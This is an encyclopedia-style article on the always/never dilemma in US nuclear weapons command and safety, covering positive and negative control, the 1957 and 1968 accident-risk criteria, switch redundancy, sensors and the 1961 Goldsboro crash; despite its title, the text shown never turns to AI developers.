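# The always/never dilemma: nuclear readiness, weapon safety and the comparison with AI developers

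## The two demands placed on nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapon must explode on its target whenever someone with lawful authority orders its use, and must never explode otherwise. In the United States only the president holds that authority. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, named these two demands the always/never dilemma. Insiders in the American nuclear programme call them the "always/never rule", according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's public handbook on the arsenal.

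The "always" demand fails when a valid order produces no nuclear explosion. The warhead may reach its target and not go off, an enemy may destroy the missile in its silo, or the order may never reach the crew. The "never" demand fails when there is a nuclear explosion that nobody with authority ordered. A bomber might crash and burn, setting off a bomb aboard, or an officer, a thief or an allied pilot might fire a weapon without permission.

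Feaver set out the idea in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a book on civilian control of the American nuclear arsenal. His article *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (*International Security*, 1992/93) examined newer nuclear states. Reliable information on how these states controlled their weapons was scarce, so he reasoned from the general factors that would shape any nuclear command system.

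The two demands create a dilemma because measures that help with one can hurt the other. In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, his 2017 testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Feaver gave the example of predelegation, in which leaders authorise commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. An enemy then gains less by killing the president, but more people can start a nuclear war, and one of them may be confused or disobedient. Arceneaux and Feaver write in *The Fulcrum of Fragility* that strict oversight from the top makes unwanted use less likely, but slows the response and leaves the force more exposed to an attack on its leaders or weapons. They hold that every nuclear state faces such trade-offs.

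Feaver claims that the measures can conflict, not that they always do. In the same testimony, he credited earlier leaders with improving the command system without making the dilemma worse. He also said that no single balance is best, because the right one changes with technology and the adversary.

### Why deterrence depends on "always"

Any army wants its weapons to fire, but reliability has an additional role for nuclear weapons because their main purpose is deterrence, which means persuading an adversary not to attack by making retaliation look certain enough. Feaver reasons that if an adversary believes a massive or cleverly designed first strike would leave the American force unusable, it has a strong reason in a crisis to strike, and to strike early. A weakness on the "always" side can therefore cause the war that the weapons exist to prevent. Leaders of the country with the vulnerable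 force face a similar pressure, since they may think they must use their weapons or lose them.

For this reason Feaver distinguishes a system that fails safe, where a fault leaves a weapon harmless, from one that "fails impotent", where faults leave the president with no usable weapon. Feaver warns that design features that raise the risk of failing impotent could undermine deterrence.

This argument concerns the force as a whole. One dud among several thousand warheads is unlikely to tempt anyone to attack, whereas a single accidental explosion would be a catastrophe and, Feaver adds, might set off an escalation. For deterrence, then, "always" applies to the arsenal as a whole, while "never" applies to every weapon in it, every day. A small loss of reliability in one warhead should therefore be acceptable in exchange for a real gain in safety. War planners have a reason to see it differently,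 because a dud leaves its target standing. They use the measured reliability of each weapon system to calculate the damage they can expect on each target, as the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* explains.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied Cold War accidents and false alarms, thought that no organisation could fully satisfy both demands. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he wrote that the military commands had been "asked to do the impossible". In the passage, which Milan transcribes in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan credits Feaver with the name "always/never dilemma" and lists what political authorities wanted. The commands had to be able to destroy an enormous variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, at any time of day or year, and to do so equally well in a first strike and after a catastrophic nuclear attack on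 the United States. At the same time, they were never to have a serious accident, an accidental detonation or an unauthorised use.

Sagan concluded that the commands had performed worse than the public knew but better than anyone should reasonably have expected. He attributed the problems to inherent limits on how safe an organisation can be, rather than to incompetence. The current rules also allow for imperfect safety. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance that it will not happen.

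### The parts of a weapon and the terms for protecting it

In most modern warheads, a layer of high explosive surrounds a core of nuclear material, usually plutonium, known as the pit. Detonators set off the explosive at several points at once, the explosion squeezes the pit, and a nuclear chain reaction begins. In a thermonuclear weapon, this first explosion sets off a second, usually much larger one. A component called the firing set supplies the strong electrical pulse the detonators need.

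Before that pulse, a missile, aircraft or other delivery system has to carry the weapon to its target. Arming then readies the weapon so that a further signal, from the fuze, will operate the firing system. The fuze gives that signal at the right moment, for instance at a chosen height above the target. The journey can also serve as a check. As Feaver told the senators, American weapons carry sensors that block detonation unless the weapon goes through the exact sequence of physical effects, such as spin and changes in altitude, that belongs to an intended use. The sensors would block detonation if a bomb rolled off a trolley, for example, because it would not go through that sequence.

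A fire or a crash can set off a weapon's high explosive and scatter plutonium over the surroundings, even without any nuclear yield. Designers of the earliest bombs could keep the nuclear material apart from the explosive until shortly before use. Sealed-pit weapons, introduced in the late 1950s, have the nuclear material inside from the start.

American officials use the word "surety" for the overall protection of nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense acknowledges that the nuclear community has no universally accepted definition of the term, but its handbook treats surety as safety, security and control. Reliability is separate from these three.

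| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | No nuclear explosion, and as little spread of radioactive material as possible, in an accident | A bomb aboard a burning aircraft produces no nuclear yield |
| Security | No theft, sabotage or unauthorised access | At least two cleared people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon |
| Use control | Authorised use goes ahead, and deliberate unauthorised use does not | A permissive action link, a coded lock, blocks arming or launch until someone enters the right code |
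| Reliability | The probability that the weapon performs as designed | A warhead still works after the jolt of a missile launch |

Safety and reliability are different requirements, though people outside the field often confuse them. Reliability engineers ask what has to function, while safety engineers ask how things fail and prefer passive protections that work even if no one is there to act. A weapon must be highly reliable in the conditions its users expect, up to the moment of detonation. In an abnormal environment, such as a lightning strike or a fire on a ship, it need not work, but it must still be safe. Designers can therefore let a weapon break in a fire, provided it breaks harmlessly.

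Use control is the only term in the table that covers both demands. The Department of Defense defines it as measures that allow authorised use and "prevent or delay" unauthorised use, so a lock would fail as use control if authorised users could not open it in time or if anyone could pick it.

The department's other definitions also include readiness. Surety includes avoiding any "degradation of weapon effectiveness", and safety means protecting weapons within the constraints of operational effectiveness, time and cost. The four surety standards are all on the "never" side: no nuclear yield from an accident, no deliberate arming or launch without proper orders, no inadvertent arming or launch, and no unauthorised access. Before officials revised them to deal with digital threats, the standards had not changed in substance since 1960, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues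 Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*. The rules around the standards do not officially rank the two demands, but they call for the newest safety technology only so far as it is "consistent with operational feasibility".

### Positive and negative control

Specialists also divide the arrangements for commanding nuclear forces into positive and negative control, according to the demand they serve. Positive control ensures that an authorised order to use a weapon is carried out. It includes hardened radio links, spare command posts and crews who have practised the procedure. Negative control prevents accidental or unauthorised use through coded locks and rules that require more than one person to act. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, describes the ideal as a set of controls that would allow use as soon as the highest political authority decided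 on it, and never otherwise.

No state can build a force that fully meets both demands, because war may cut the link between the leader and the weapon. At some point every government has to remove the negative controls and give the people holding the weapons the ability to fire them. Narang studies when governments do this. The timing determines what happens if a unit loses contact with its leaders. If the unit cannot fire, the force is fail-safe, and scholars call its command system assertive. If it still can, the force is fail-deadly and the command system is delegative.

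The military tries to measure positive control. The Nautilus Institute reports that US Strategic Command tests how likely crews are to receive a valid order and take every step needed to commit a weapon.

The US Air Force used the same term differently. In 1958 President Eisenhower approved a system named "Positive Control" for Strategic Air Command (SAC) bombers, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. National authorities could order armed bombers into the air, and the crews would circle at "failsafe" points in the Arctic until they were ordered to attack or return. In the State Department's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, the Chief of Staff argued for the idea, complaining of poor early warning, slow decisions and a lack of authority to launch the alert force. Under his proposal, crews would turn back at a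 set point on their route unless they heard the "go" word.

In the wider terminology, that rule is a negative control. The scheme served both demands, since an early take-off protected the bombers from a surprise attack and requiring a second order kept the take-off from automatically leading to an attack.

Feaver divides command and control into three parts: hardware, such as the lock on a weapon; software, meaning the rules on who holds the codes; and "wetware", the people. In his view the people matter most and the hardware least. He also describes a "paradox of control". The more tightly senior leaders restrict their subordinates, even at the risk of leaving them unable to do their jobs, the more reason those subordinates have to find ways round the restrictions, and the leaders may never learn of it. A control that looks strong on paper can therefore be weak in the field, and adding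 another may not help.

### Who argued for which demand

The Department of Energy and the Department of Defense share responsibility for American nuclear weapons. Two civilian laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, design the nuclear parts, and a third, Sandia, engineers most of the rest, including the arming, firing and locking components. The laboratories work under the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy. For much of the Cold War, the Atomic Energy Commission oversaw them. The stated purpose of the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) is to prevent unintended or unauthorised detonation and deliberate unauthorised use. The Department of Defense specifies what a weapon must be able to do. The armed services have custody of the weapon for most of its life and have to carry out the war plan.

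This division gave the laboratories a reason to press for "never" and the services a reason to guard "always". *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014) describes one clash between these priorities. In the 1970s, two Sandia scientists, Glenn Fowler and Robert Peurifoy, briefed officials on the risk that heat could arm a weapon, and brought circuit boards that had burned in real incidents. Donald Cotter, a senior Pentagon official, replied, "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe." But Cotter had worked at Sandia, and Burr notes that officials also disagreed within the military and within the civilian agencies, so where a person worked was a fair but imperfect guide to their view.

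The White House wanted both, but presidents differed on which was more urgent. Eisenhower shared nuclear weapons with NATO allies. *Always/Never*, a Sandia National Laboratories release about its documentary of the same name, recounts that Kennedy's administration wanted more assurance that nobody could use the weapons without the president's consent, and that Sandia supplied the locks. Congress has no part in giving the order to use nuclear weapons, but it controls the money and can demand answers. Feaver credits "far-seeing congressional advocates" with pressing for the locks.

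### Which way practice leaned

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a scholar and campaigner against nuclear weapons, did not accept that the two demands had ever been in balance. He told Burr that for many decades, command and control of the most destructive part of the American force leaned "much more strongly toward always". He cited SAC's heavy reliance on launching missiles on warning of an attack, the lack of locking codes on Minuteman missiles until 1977, and the extensive authority that presidents gave commanders in advance.

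In *Mad Fiction*, a review of Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control*, Blair (2014) also concluded that launching the forces took priority over preventing accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. A declassified document that Schlosser obtained lists at least 1,200 American weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. Blair was surprised that none had ever detonated at full scale, and he partly credited engineers and handlers who often lacked the information they needed.

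Blair's "never" is broader than Feaver's because it includes mistaken use, such as a president ordering a launch because of a false alarm. That order would be valid, so no lock or authentication code would stop it. Blair's three examples all come from the command of strategic forces, where his case is strongest. We can learn little from them about warhead design or about the shorter-range weapons in Europe, which had locks well before Minuteman did.

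Blair also did not think that favouring "always" had secured it. Secret American studies found that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill American leaders and destroy their means of sending launch orders, and Soviet command was fragile too. By his account, planners on both sides came to doubt that they could retaliate, and so preferred to strike first while their leaders and communications were still intact.

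## How much risk of accidental detonation was accepted

A weapon with a single switch shows why the two demands conflict. Suppose current can reach the detonators only through that switch. The switch can close by mistake, with probability *s*, which might set off the weapon in an accident. It can also fail to close on command, with probability *d*, which makes the weapon a dud. Let both probabilities be 1 in 1,000.

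To make an accidental detonation less likely, a designer can connect two of these switches in series, so that current flows only when both close. The probability that an accident closes both is *s*², or 1 in a million. But either switch can now block a proper command, so the probability of a dud roughly doubles, to 1 − (1 − *d*)², or about 2 in 1,000. Connecting the two switches in parallel, so that current can pass through either, has the opposite effect.

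In the late 1950s, Sandia's engineers wanted missile warheads to have additional switches that would close only after sensing a real flight. Weaver recounts in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that the US Army resisted on the grounds that another switch would hurt reliability.

With four switches, a designer can do better on both counts:

| Arrangement | Closes by mistake | Fails to close on command |
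|---|---|---|
| One switch | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two in series | 1 in a million | about 2 in 1,000 |
| Two in parallel | about 2 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Two parallel pairs, joined in series | about 4 in a million | about 2 in a million |
| Two series pairs, joined in parallel | about 2 in a million | about 4 in a million |

In the fourth row, each parallel pair closes by mistake about 2 times in 1,000. Current flows by mistake only if both pairs close, so the chance of that is 4 in a million. A pair fails on command only if both its switches fail, which happens once in a million. Either pair can block the command, so the chance that the whole circuit fails on command is 2 in a million.

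*Reliable circuits using less reliable relays* (Moore and Shannon, 1956) shows in general that enough relays (electrically operated switches), connected in the right way, can form a circuit far more reliable than any one of them. Redundancy can therefore ease the conflict between "always" and "never", but each extra part adds weight to the warhead and needs testing. The designer still has to choose between the last two arrangements in the table, and so slightly favour one demand.

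### Failures with a shared cause

These figures all assume that the switches fail independently. Moore and Shannon assumed the same of their relays, according to *Brick-wall lattice paths and applications* (2018), a mathematical paper on such networks. The assumption is doubtful in a crash or fire, because the same impact or heat can reach every switch at once.

If 1% of a switch's mistaken closures come from a cause that closes both switches in a series pair, and each switch has a 0.001 chance of closing by mistake, the chance that this cause closes both is 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. Independent failures add about 1 in a million, so the total is about 1.1 in 100,000, roughly eleven times the risk from independent failures alone. A third switch in series would hardly help, since the shared cause would close it too. Even if shared causes made up only 0.1% of mistaken closures, the total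 for two switches would be about 2 in a million, twice the risk from independent failures.

An accident in 1961 came close to causing a nuclear detonation. A B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. Weaver, citing a later Sandia memo, recounts that the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb. Multiplying separate failure probabilities for the three mechanisms would have made this seem almost impossible.

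Shared causes can also be hard to see on a drawing. Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961) warned of "sneak" circuits, in which parts that are each safe alone interact to create an unsafe condition. It added that any one group found it increasingly difficult to analyse a whole weapon system in detail.

### Natural disasters as a yardstick

No arrangement of switches can eliminate the risk of an accidental detonation, so someone had to decide how much risk was acceptable. The Army's Office of Special Weapons Development tried to set a limit in a 1955 study, *Acceptable Military Risks from Accidental Detonation of Atomic Weapons*. No copy seems to be public. Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor who works on nuclear risk, appealed for one on the Federation of American Scientists' website.

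The study's conclusions survive in the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957). Hellman and others call this the "Sandia report", but military analysts at Sandia Base in New Mexico wrote it, not the Sandia laboratory. According to the analysts, the Army took the major American catastrophes of the previous 50 years and assigned each an equivalent nuclear yield, based on the deaths and property damage it caused. It then plotted how often disasters of each size had happened. The Army reasoned that because the nation had survived these disasters, it could survive accidental nuclear explosions at a similar rate. It proposed accepting roughly that rate in wartime and about a tenth of it in peacetime.

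Hellman reproduces the peacetime limits in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*. Each limit applies to all weapons of a given size across the whole country combined.

| Yield of the weapon | Acceptable rate of accidental explosions |
|---|---|
| Above 10 megatons | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| 1 to 10 megatons | 1 in 20,000 per year |
| 100 to 1,000 kilotons | 3 in 10,000 per year |
| 10 to 100 kilotons | 1 in 500 per year |
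| 1 to 10 kilotons | 1 in 125 per year |
| 0.1 to 1 kiloton | 1 in 20 per year |

Later accounts, including Weaver's, give the limits as 1 in 100,000 a year for a hydrogen bomb and 1 in 125 for an atomic bomb, but these are only two of the six rows. Together, the six rows allow an accidental nuclear explosion about once every 17 years, or a 45% chance of at least one in a decade. Most of that risk comes from the smallest weapons.

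Hellman thought the work sloppy. He assumed that natural disasters kill about 500 Americans a year and that the Army wanted accidental explosions to kill no more than that on average. A limit of 1 in 100,000 would then imply 50 million deaths from one very large bomb, which he called ridiculous. But according to the 1957 analysts, the Army matched explosions with disasters of similar size rather than equalising average deaths, and its peacetime limits were already about a tenth of the disaster rate.

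The yardstick has a more serious weakness, which the 1957 analysts recognised. A yield calculated from deaths and damage leaves out how people might react to an accident. People tend to see a flood as tragic but unavoidable, whereas they would probably blame an accidental nuclear explosion on an "irresponsible" military and its scientists. An enemy might use the confusion to attack, or American commanders might mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate.

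### From a national rate to a limit for each weapon

A designer working on one bomb needs a limit for that bomb. The 1957 analysts used a simple formula:

*acceptable probability per weapon = acceptable accidents per year × years in the stockpile ÷ number of weapons*

They assumed that each weapon stayed in the stockpile for ten years. If the country had 1,000 weapons above 10 megatons, for example, the limit for each would be 0.00001 × 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10 million over its life.

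The analysts recommended the same figure, 1 in 10 million per weapon per stockpile life, as the design goal for all weapons. The goal covered every cause of explosion, including human error and sabotage. They assumed that human error would cause about ten times as many accidental explosions as component failure, so they allowed components only a tenth of the total risk. They said they based that ratio on limited knowledge and "educated guesses".

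They also warned that safety features carried to the extreme would make weapons less reliable and might leave the military with a weapon it could not use. They doubted that the services would accept any further loss of reliability.

If the goal proved unworkable, looser limits would apply, especially to weapons ready for use, such as bombs loaded on waiting aircraft. The limit was 1 in 50,000 for a ready weapon above 10 kilotons, 200 times looser than the goal, and 1 in 10,000 for smaller ready weapons. The analysts calculated that this gave a 78% chance of no accidental explosion among ready weapons of 1 to 10 kilotons over ten years, so they were prepared to accept a 22% chance of at least one. Hellman thought ten years was far too short a period.

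The analysts classified a missile warhead's premature explosion by where it happened. An explosion over friendly troops or towns was an accident, and a strict limit applied. Once the missile had passed them, the analysts counted a premature explosion as a dud, which planners would include in their reliability figures.

### The 1968 criteria

The 1957 report's survey of military requirements found limits for weapons in storage that ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, with no explanation of the difference. The confusion continued into the late 1960s when, according to Weaver, some agencies calculated the chance of a nuclear explosion once an accident had happened, while others multiplied that by the chance of the accident. It was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or the whole stockpile, or to a year or a lifetime.

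Carl Walske chaired the Military Liaison Committee, which dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission on behalf of the Department of Defense. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), an insider's history, describes his concern about requirements that typically limited the probability of an accidental detonation to 1 in a million without giving a unit, such as per weapon. If the limit applied to each weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 weapons gave the nation a risk of 1 in 100, which nobody in authority could accept.

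Sandia's engineers told Walske that they had meant a risk of 1 in a million for each weapon in each accident. He and the engineers kept that limit for accidents and added a stricter one, 1 in a billion per weapon, for everyday conditions. With 10,000 weapons, that gave a national risk of 1 in 100,000, which seemed politically tolerable. The stricter limit was therefore based on the size of the stockpile and a judgement about politics, not on an estimate of how many people an explosion would kill.

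Walske sent the limits to the Atomic Energy Commission on 14 March 1968, and a separate memo on one-point safety followed in April. Both appear in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of an expert panel under the physicist Sidney Drell.

| Situation | What must not happen | Maximum probability |
|---|---|---|
| Normal environments, before the prearm signal | Premature nuclear detonation caused by component malfunctions | 1 in a billion per weapon lifetime |
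| Abnormal environments, before the prearm signal | Premature nuclear detonation caused by component malfunctions | 1 in a million per warhead exposure or accident |
| High explosive detonates from any one point | Nuclear yield above the equivalent of 4 pounds of TNT | 1 in a million |

A weapon must receive the prearm signal before final arming can begin. According to *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012), this signal in Walske's letter was the acceleration of launch. The first two limits apply when the weapon receives no signals except specified ones, such as those used for monitoring. Walske allowed missile warheads a much higher risk, 1 in 10,000, between launch and the final arming signal.

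The choice between the first two limits depends on whether the weapon is required to work, since an abnormal environment is one in which it need not. A fire, crash or flood of that kind therefore raises the permitted risk of the weapon exploding a thousandfold, although the two limits use different units.

The one-point rule deals with a different danger, that a bullet, a fragment or a hard impact could set off the high explosive at a single place. The explosion would then squeeze the pit unevenly, but it might still start a chain reaction. The rule's limit of four pounds of TNT is less than 1/500,000 of a kiloton, so it allows almost no nuclear contribution. This threshold predates the 1968 memo, since Sandia Corporation described it in 1961 as an existing guideline. The memo also required one-point safety to be inherent in the nuclear design, without relying on a separate safing device.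 A weapon that relied on such a device could become unsafe if the device operated too early.

The accident limit applies once an accident has happened. It covers each warhead separately, so a crash involving four bombs counts as four exposures, each with its own limit of 1 in a million. It does not restrict how often bombers may crash, which depends on how often the Air Force flies them with weapons aboard. The criteria also do not cover a missile launch ordered because of a false alarm, for which later writers proposed a separate numerical limit.

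Walske told the Commission that he did not expect the new standards to add to the time or cost of developing weapons. Wolfgang, of Sandia, later wrote that they posed significant engineering and production challenges. The standards are still the basis of American practice. Bleek, a nonproliferation scholar, gave the same two figures for accidental detonation in Live Science's *What stops nuclear weapons from accidentally detonating?*

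### What the accident record can show

The United States has recorded 32 nuclear weapon accidents, and none produced a nuclear yield. This is very weak evidence that the weapons met the 1968 limits, because 32 accidents are too few to measure a probability as small as 1 in a million.

Suppose each accident has the same probability *p* of producing a nuclear yield. The chance of seeing none in 32 accidents is (1 − *p*)³². If *p* were 8.9%, that chance would be 5%, so at the usual 95% confidence level the record rules out only probabilities above about 9% per accident. That upper bound is 90,000 times the limit of 1 in a million. Supporting the limit from accidents alone would require about three million accidents with no nuclear yield.

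Even the 9% bound is too low, because many of the 32 accidents could not have produced a nuclear explosion. The earliest weapons had a removable capsule of nuclear material. Wolfgang writes that in several accidents the high explosive went off with no live capsule present, and in several more the capsule was aboard but not inside the weapon. One accident involved two capsules and no weapon. If only half of the 32 accidents involved complete weapons, the bound rises to about 17%.

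Counting weapons instead of accidents improves the figure, since some bombers carried several weapons. But bombs in the same crash go through much the same fire and impact, so they are not independent tests. Even if all 1,200 weapons on the declassified incident list were complete and counted as independent tests, the bound would be about 1 in 400. The accidents also involved many different designs, some long retired, so no single figure describes the weapons in today's stockpile.

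Laboratory tests have the same problem. To show with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is no higher than 1 in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 tests without a failure. For 1 in a million, they need about three million. Wolfgang considers a probability of 1 in a million "almost impossible to verify" by testing, because the tests would require far more parts than anyone would ever build for the weapons. According to Weaver, Sandia's own safety group had decided at about the time of Walske's letter that too few weapons had been through accidents to give a meaningful estimate.

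### Whether design can support the numbers

The Drell panel wrote that a weapon's compliance with the 1968 limits was "physically impossible to confirm quantitatively for all contingencies". Nuclear weapons and their missiles are too complex to model in every detail, and nobody can foresee every kind of accident. The panel saw "nothing magic" in figures such as 1 in a million, though it considered them demanding and wanted designers to do better where they could.

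Weaver accepts that accidents are unpredictable but thinks physical design can still support the limits. Modern warheads keep their firing parts behind barriers, with strong links that admit only a special signal and weak links that fail early and leave the weapon inert. He argues that because these protections are passive, designers can predict that the weapon will fail safely without knowing exactly how hot the fire will be or how the aircraft will hit the ground. If two independent safety subsystems each fail once in 1,000 accidents, both will fail in one accident in a million.

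The House Armed Services Committee panel agreed with part of this. It reported that tests and detailed analysis gave confidence that a single strong link had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, over a very broad range of accidents. A warhead therefore needed two strong links.

This approach makes testing manageable, since a few thousand trials can support a claim of 1 in 1,000. But it relies heavily on the two subsystems failing independently. The combined figure holds only if the chance that one cause defeats both is well below 1 in a million, which is at least as hard to establish by testing as the original limit. Engineers have to argue from physics instead, for example that the two switches are designed to respond to unrelated signals. Weaver acknowledges that independence becomes harder to achieve as a design grows more complex.

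Rowan (2015), in *Nuclear Scholars Initiative*, a collection of papers by young specialists, adds that redundant safety parts can interact in unforeseen ways and all fail together. She quotes a 2014 Department of Defense manual, which says that some combinations of abnormal environments "may not have been tested extensively for their combined effects". In 1964, a bomber slid off an icy runway in Indiana and burned, exposing its bombs to extreme cold and then intense heat, a combination their designers had not anticipated.

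Arguments from physics also depend on good models, and some of the older models were wrong. In the late 1980s, faster computers let the laboratories simulate explosions in three dimensions instead of two. The Drell panel reported that the earlier calculations had been inadequate and sometimes misleading, and that an unintended nuclear detonation was more likely for some warheads in the stockpile than experts had believed. Arguments from physics are therefore most convincing for simple protections, such as a part that reliably melts before the barrier around it fails, and less convincing for how a whole weapon would behave in a violent accident.

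Human error is the hardest part of the risk to calculate. The 1957 analysts thought it would cause most accidental explosions, but Walske's limits on accidental detonation cover only component malfunctions. Rowan found that the laboratories' assessments include human error during manufacture, testing and maintenance, but perhaps not during deployment. She was sceptical of the figures risk analysts use for human error. In one published example from 1998, an analyst put the chance that a navy operator would press a power button too early at 1 in a million. The analyst's only evidence was that the operator was well trained.

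The Drell panel still wanted the laboratories to calculate such probabilities, because the work shows where the largest risks lie. Engineers could then look for technology that removes those risks. The panel added that in any dispute, those who want to deploy a weapon should have to prove it safe, and that a lack of evidence that it is unsafe should not be enough.

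## How warheads were made safe in accidents

The first atomic bombs were safe in storage because they were incomplete. Crews assembled the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs on the Pacific island of Tinian just before the attacks. According to *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011), a green plug short-circuited each assembled bomb's electrical system until someone replaced it, before release, with a red plug that completed the circuits.

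Later bombs had a removable capsule of nuclear material, which crews stored in a container called a birdcage and usually put into the bomb in flight. If the aircraft crashed before then, the high explosive might go off, but without the capsule it could not start a chain reaction. In its 1961 report, Sandia Corporation described peacetime safety in those years as "essentially guaranteed". But preparing a bomb was slow, and in the late 1940s it took a highly trained crew many hours. By the early 1950s, it took a few hours or less, and an automatic mechanism could insert the capsule on the way to the target.

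Wolfgang lists other problems with capsules. The military had to keep track of them, they exposed workers to radiation, and inserting one in mid-flight was risky. Inserting a capsule into a warhead during a missile's flight was impractical, so the design suited only bombs.

Hours of preparation were acceptable only while planners expected long warning of an attack, and better Soviet delivery systems were shortening that warning. Stevens, who spent most of his career on weapon safety at Sandia, recounts that Strategic Air Command (SAC) gave up some of the protection before designers did. From about 1956, it kept some bombers fuelled and loaded around the clock, with the capsules already in the insertion mechanism, and nobody told the Atomic Energy Commission. Stevens considered these bombs less safe than peacetime deployment required. The capsules also gave off heat, and the mechanism became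 unreliable when they stayed in it for long.

Sealed-pit weapons began to enter the stockpile in 1957. According to Sandia Corporation, designers adopted them because the design used nuclear material more efficiently. Around the same time, the services wanted "wooden bombs", which would need almost no maintenance, and bombers that could take off within minutes. Sealed pits suited both demands, but every weapon now contained everything it needed for a nuclear explosion.

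In 1958, the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of accidental detonation a "negligible factor", and a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero". Both statements appear in documents collected in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). A 1959 Sandia study, apparently by the physicist Carl Carlson, used accident data that he had to collect from reluctant armed services. It concluded that absolute safety was impossible if weapons had to be ready, and that designers would have to "play the percentages".

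### Switches and sensors

With the nuclear material permanently in place, designers had to keep electrical energy away from the detonators instead. Many bombs relied on a ready/safe switch, which a small motor turned when it received 28 volts from the aircraft. The crew operated the switch from a control box, usually the T-249. Stevens reports that two simple switching operations were enough to arm a bomb. In 1958 and 1959, SAC's bombers received an improved box and a separate "war-peace switch", so a second crew member had to confirm the decision.

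These changes made a crew's mistake less likely, but they did not protect against stray electricity. An aircraft has many wires carrying 28 volts. Weaver explains that in a crash, a loose wire or a short circuit could apply that voltage to the motor, close the switch and then energise the firing circuit.

The second kind of protection was the environmental sensing device, a switch that closed only when it sensed physical conditions such as acceleration or air pressure. Stevens helped introduce these sensors in the W49, a warhead for the first American long-range missiles. In January 1958, he told an Air Force safety group that the warhead was inert without two separate 28-volt signals, which it would receive only in flight. But the group concluded that anyone who understood the circuits could supply the signals with a little equipment and time, so guards would have to be the main protection.

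Stevens's supervisor, Robert Peurifoy, wanted protection inside the warhead as well. He added a pair of switches that interrupted an arming line until they sensed the missile slowing as it re-entered the atmosphere. The Army, which was developing the Jupiter missile to carry the same warhead, objected. Picatinny Arsenal, an Army design centre, was building Jupiter's own arming equipment, which also sensed the missile's trajectory. Captain Samuel Skemp, an Army project officer, argued that the new switches might interfere with this equipment during re-entry, when it had to work. He also doubted that the switches would improve safety.

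Peurifoy and his colleagues did not have time for a long dispute, so they turned the switches round to close under the acceleration of launch, well before re-entry. They also changed the name from "trajectory sensing device" to "environmental sensing device", which sounded less like part of the arming system. The Air Force group endorsed the idea, but Stevens writes that the Army never accepted the need for the sensors.

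The Army's concern about reliability was reasonable. Livermore's first mechanical safing device, which a physicist had designed in a hurry, had a spring-driven motor. It worked in tests in ordinary air, but there was no oxygen inside a sealed weapon, and the sliding metal surfaces there needed more force than the spring could supply. Routine tests of stockpiled weapons eventually revealed the fault, and the repair was expensive. A device added for safety had made the weapons less reliable, and by Stevens's account the Navy was slow to forgive the engineers.

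The sensors were also hard to make. The model Sandia chose for most of the stockpile had a piston whose diameter had to be accurate to within 20 millionths of an inch. Stevens says the effort to manufacture it led Willis Whitfield of Sandia to invent the clean room. The sensors strained relations with users too. Sandia staff called them "goofproofers", and Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel, according to the National Security Archive (2022).

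A sensor of this kind protects well against mistakes in storage and handling. It protects much less well when an aircraft carrying the bomb breaks up, because the bomb then falls much as it would in an attack.

### Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961, the right wing of a B-52 on airborne alert failed near Goldsboro, North Carolina. The aircraft broke up between 2,000 and 10,000 feet, and five of the eight crew survived. Its two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of 4 megatons, fell to the ground. Sandia's investigators worked out what happened to each bomb as it fell, and the National Security Archive has published their reports.

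| Part of the bomb | Role in a deliberate drop | First bomb | Second bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safing pins | Removing them lets a generator supply electrical power | The break-up pulled them out | The break-up also started the fuzing sequence |
| Parachute | Slows the fall | Opened | Did not open |
| Timer and high-voltage battery | The timer starts the battery, a step towards arming | The battery started | The battery did not start |
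| Arm/safe switch | At "arm", it allows the firing signal through | Stayed at "safe" | The impact turned it to "armed" but damaged its contacts |
| Condition on landing | | Almost intact | Broken apart |

In a real attack, the crew would remove the pins by pulling lanyards. When the aircraft broke up, the bombs moved away from it and the lanyards pulled out the pins. The first bomb's parachute then opened, and its timer and battery operated as they would have over a target. These parts responded to the bomb's release and fall, and could not detect whether anyone had decided to drop it. After the break-up, only the arm/safe switch interrupted the normal sequence.

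The second bomb was much further from exploding than the first, because its battery had never started and its broken contacts could not carry the current. It may have looked more dangerous to the people who found it, because its switch indicated "armed".

Engineers knew the lanyards were a problem before the B-52 crashed. General Thomas Power, the head of SAC, had complained about them in 1959, though for operational reasons, and a programme to remove them was already under way. According to Stevens, the modification kits were also available by then. After the accident, the military took this type of bomb off alert and stored it until crews had installed the kits.

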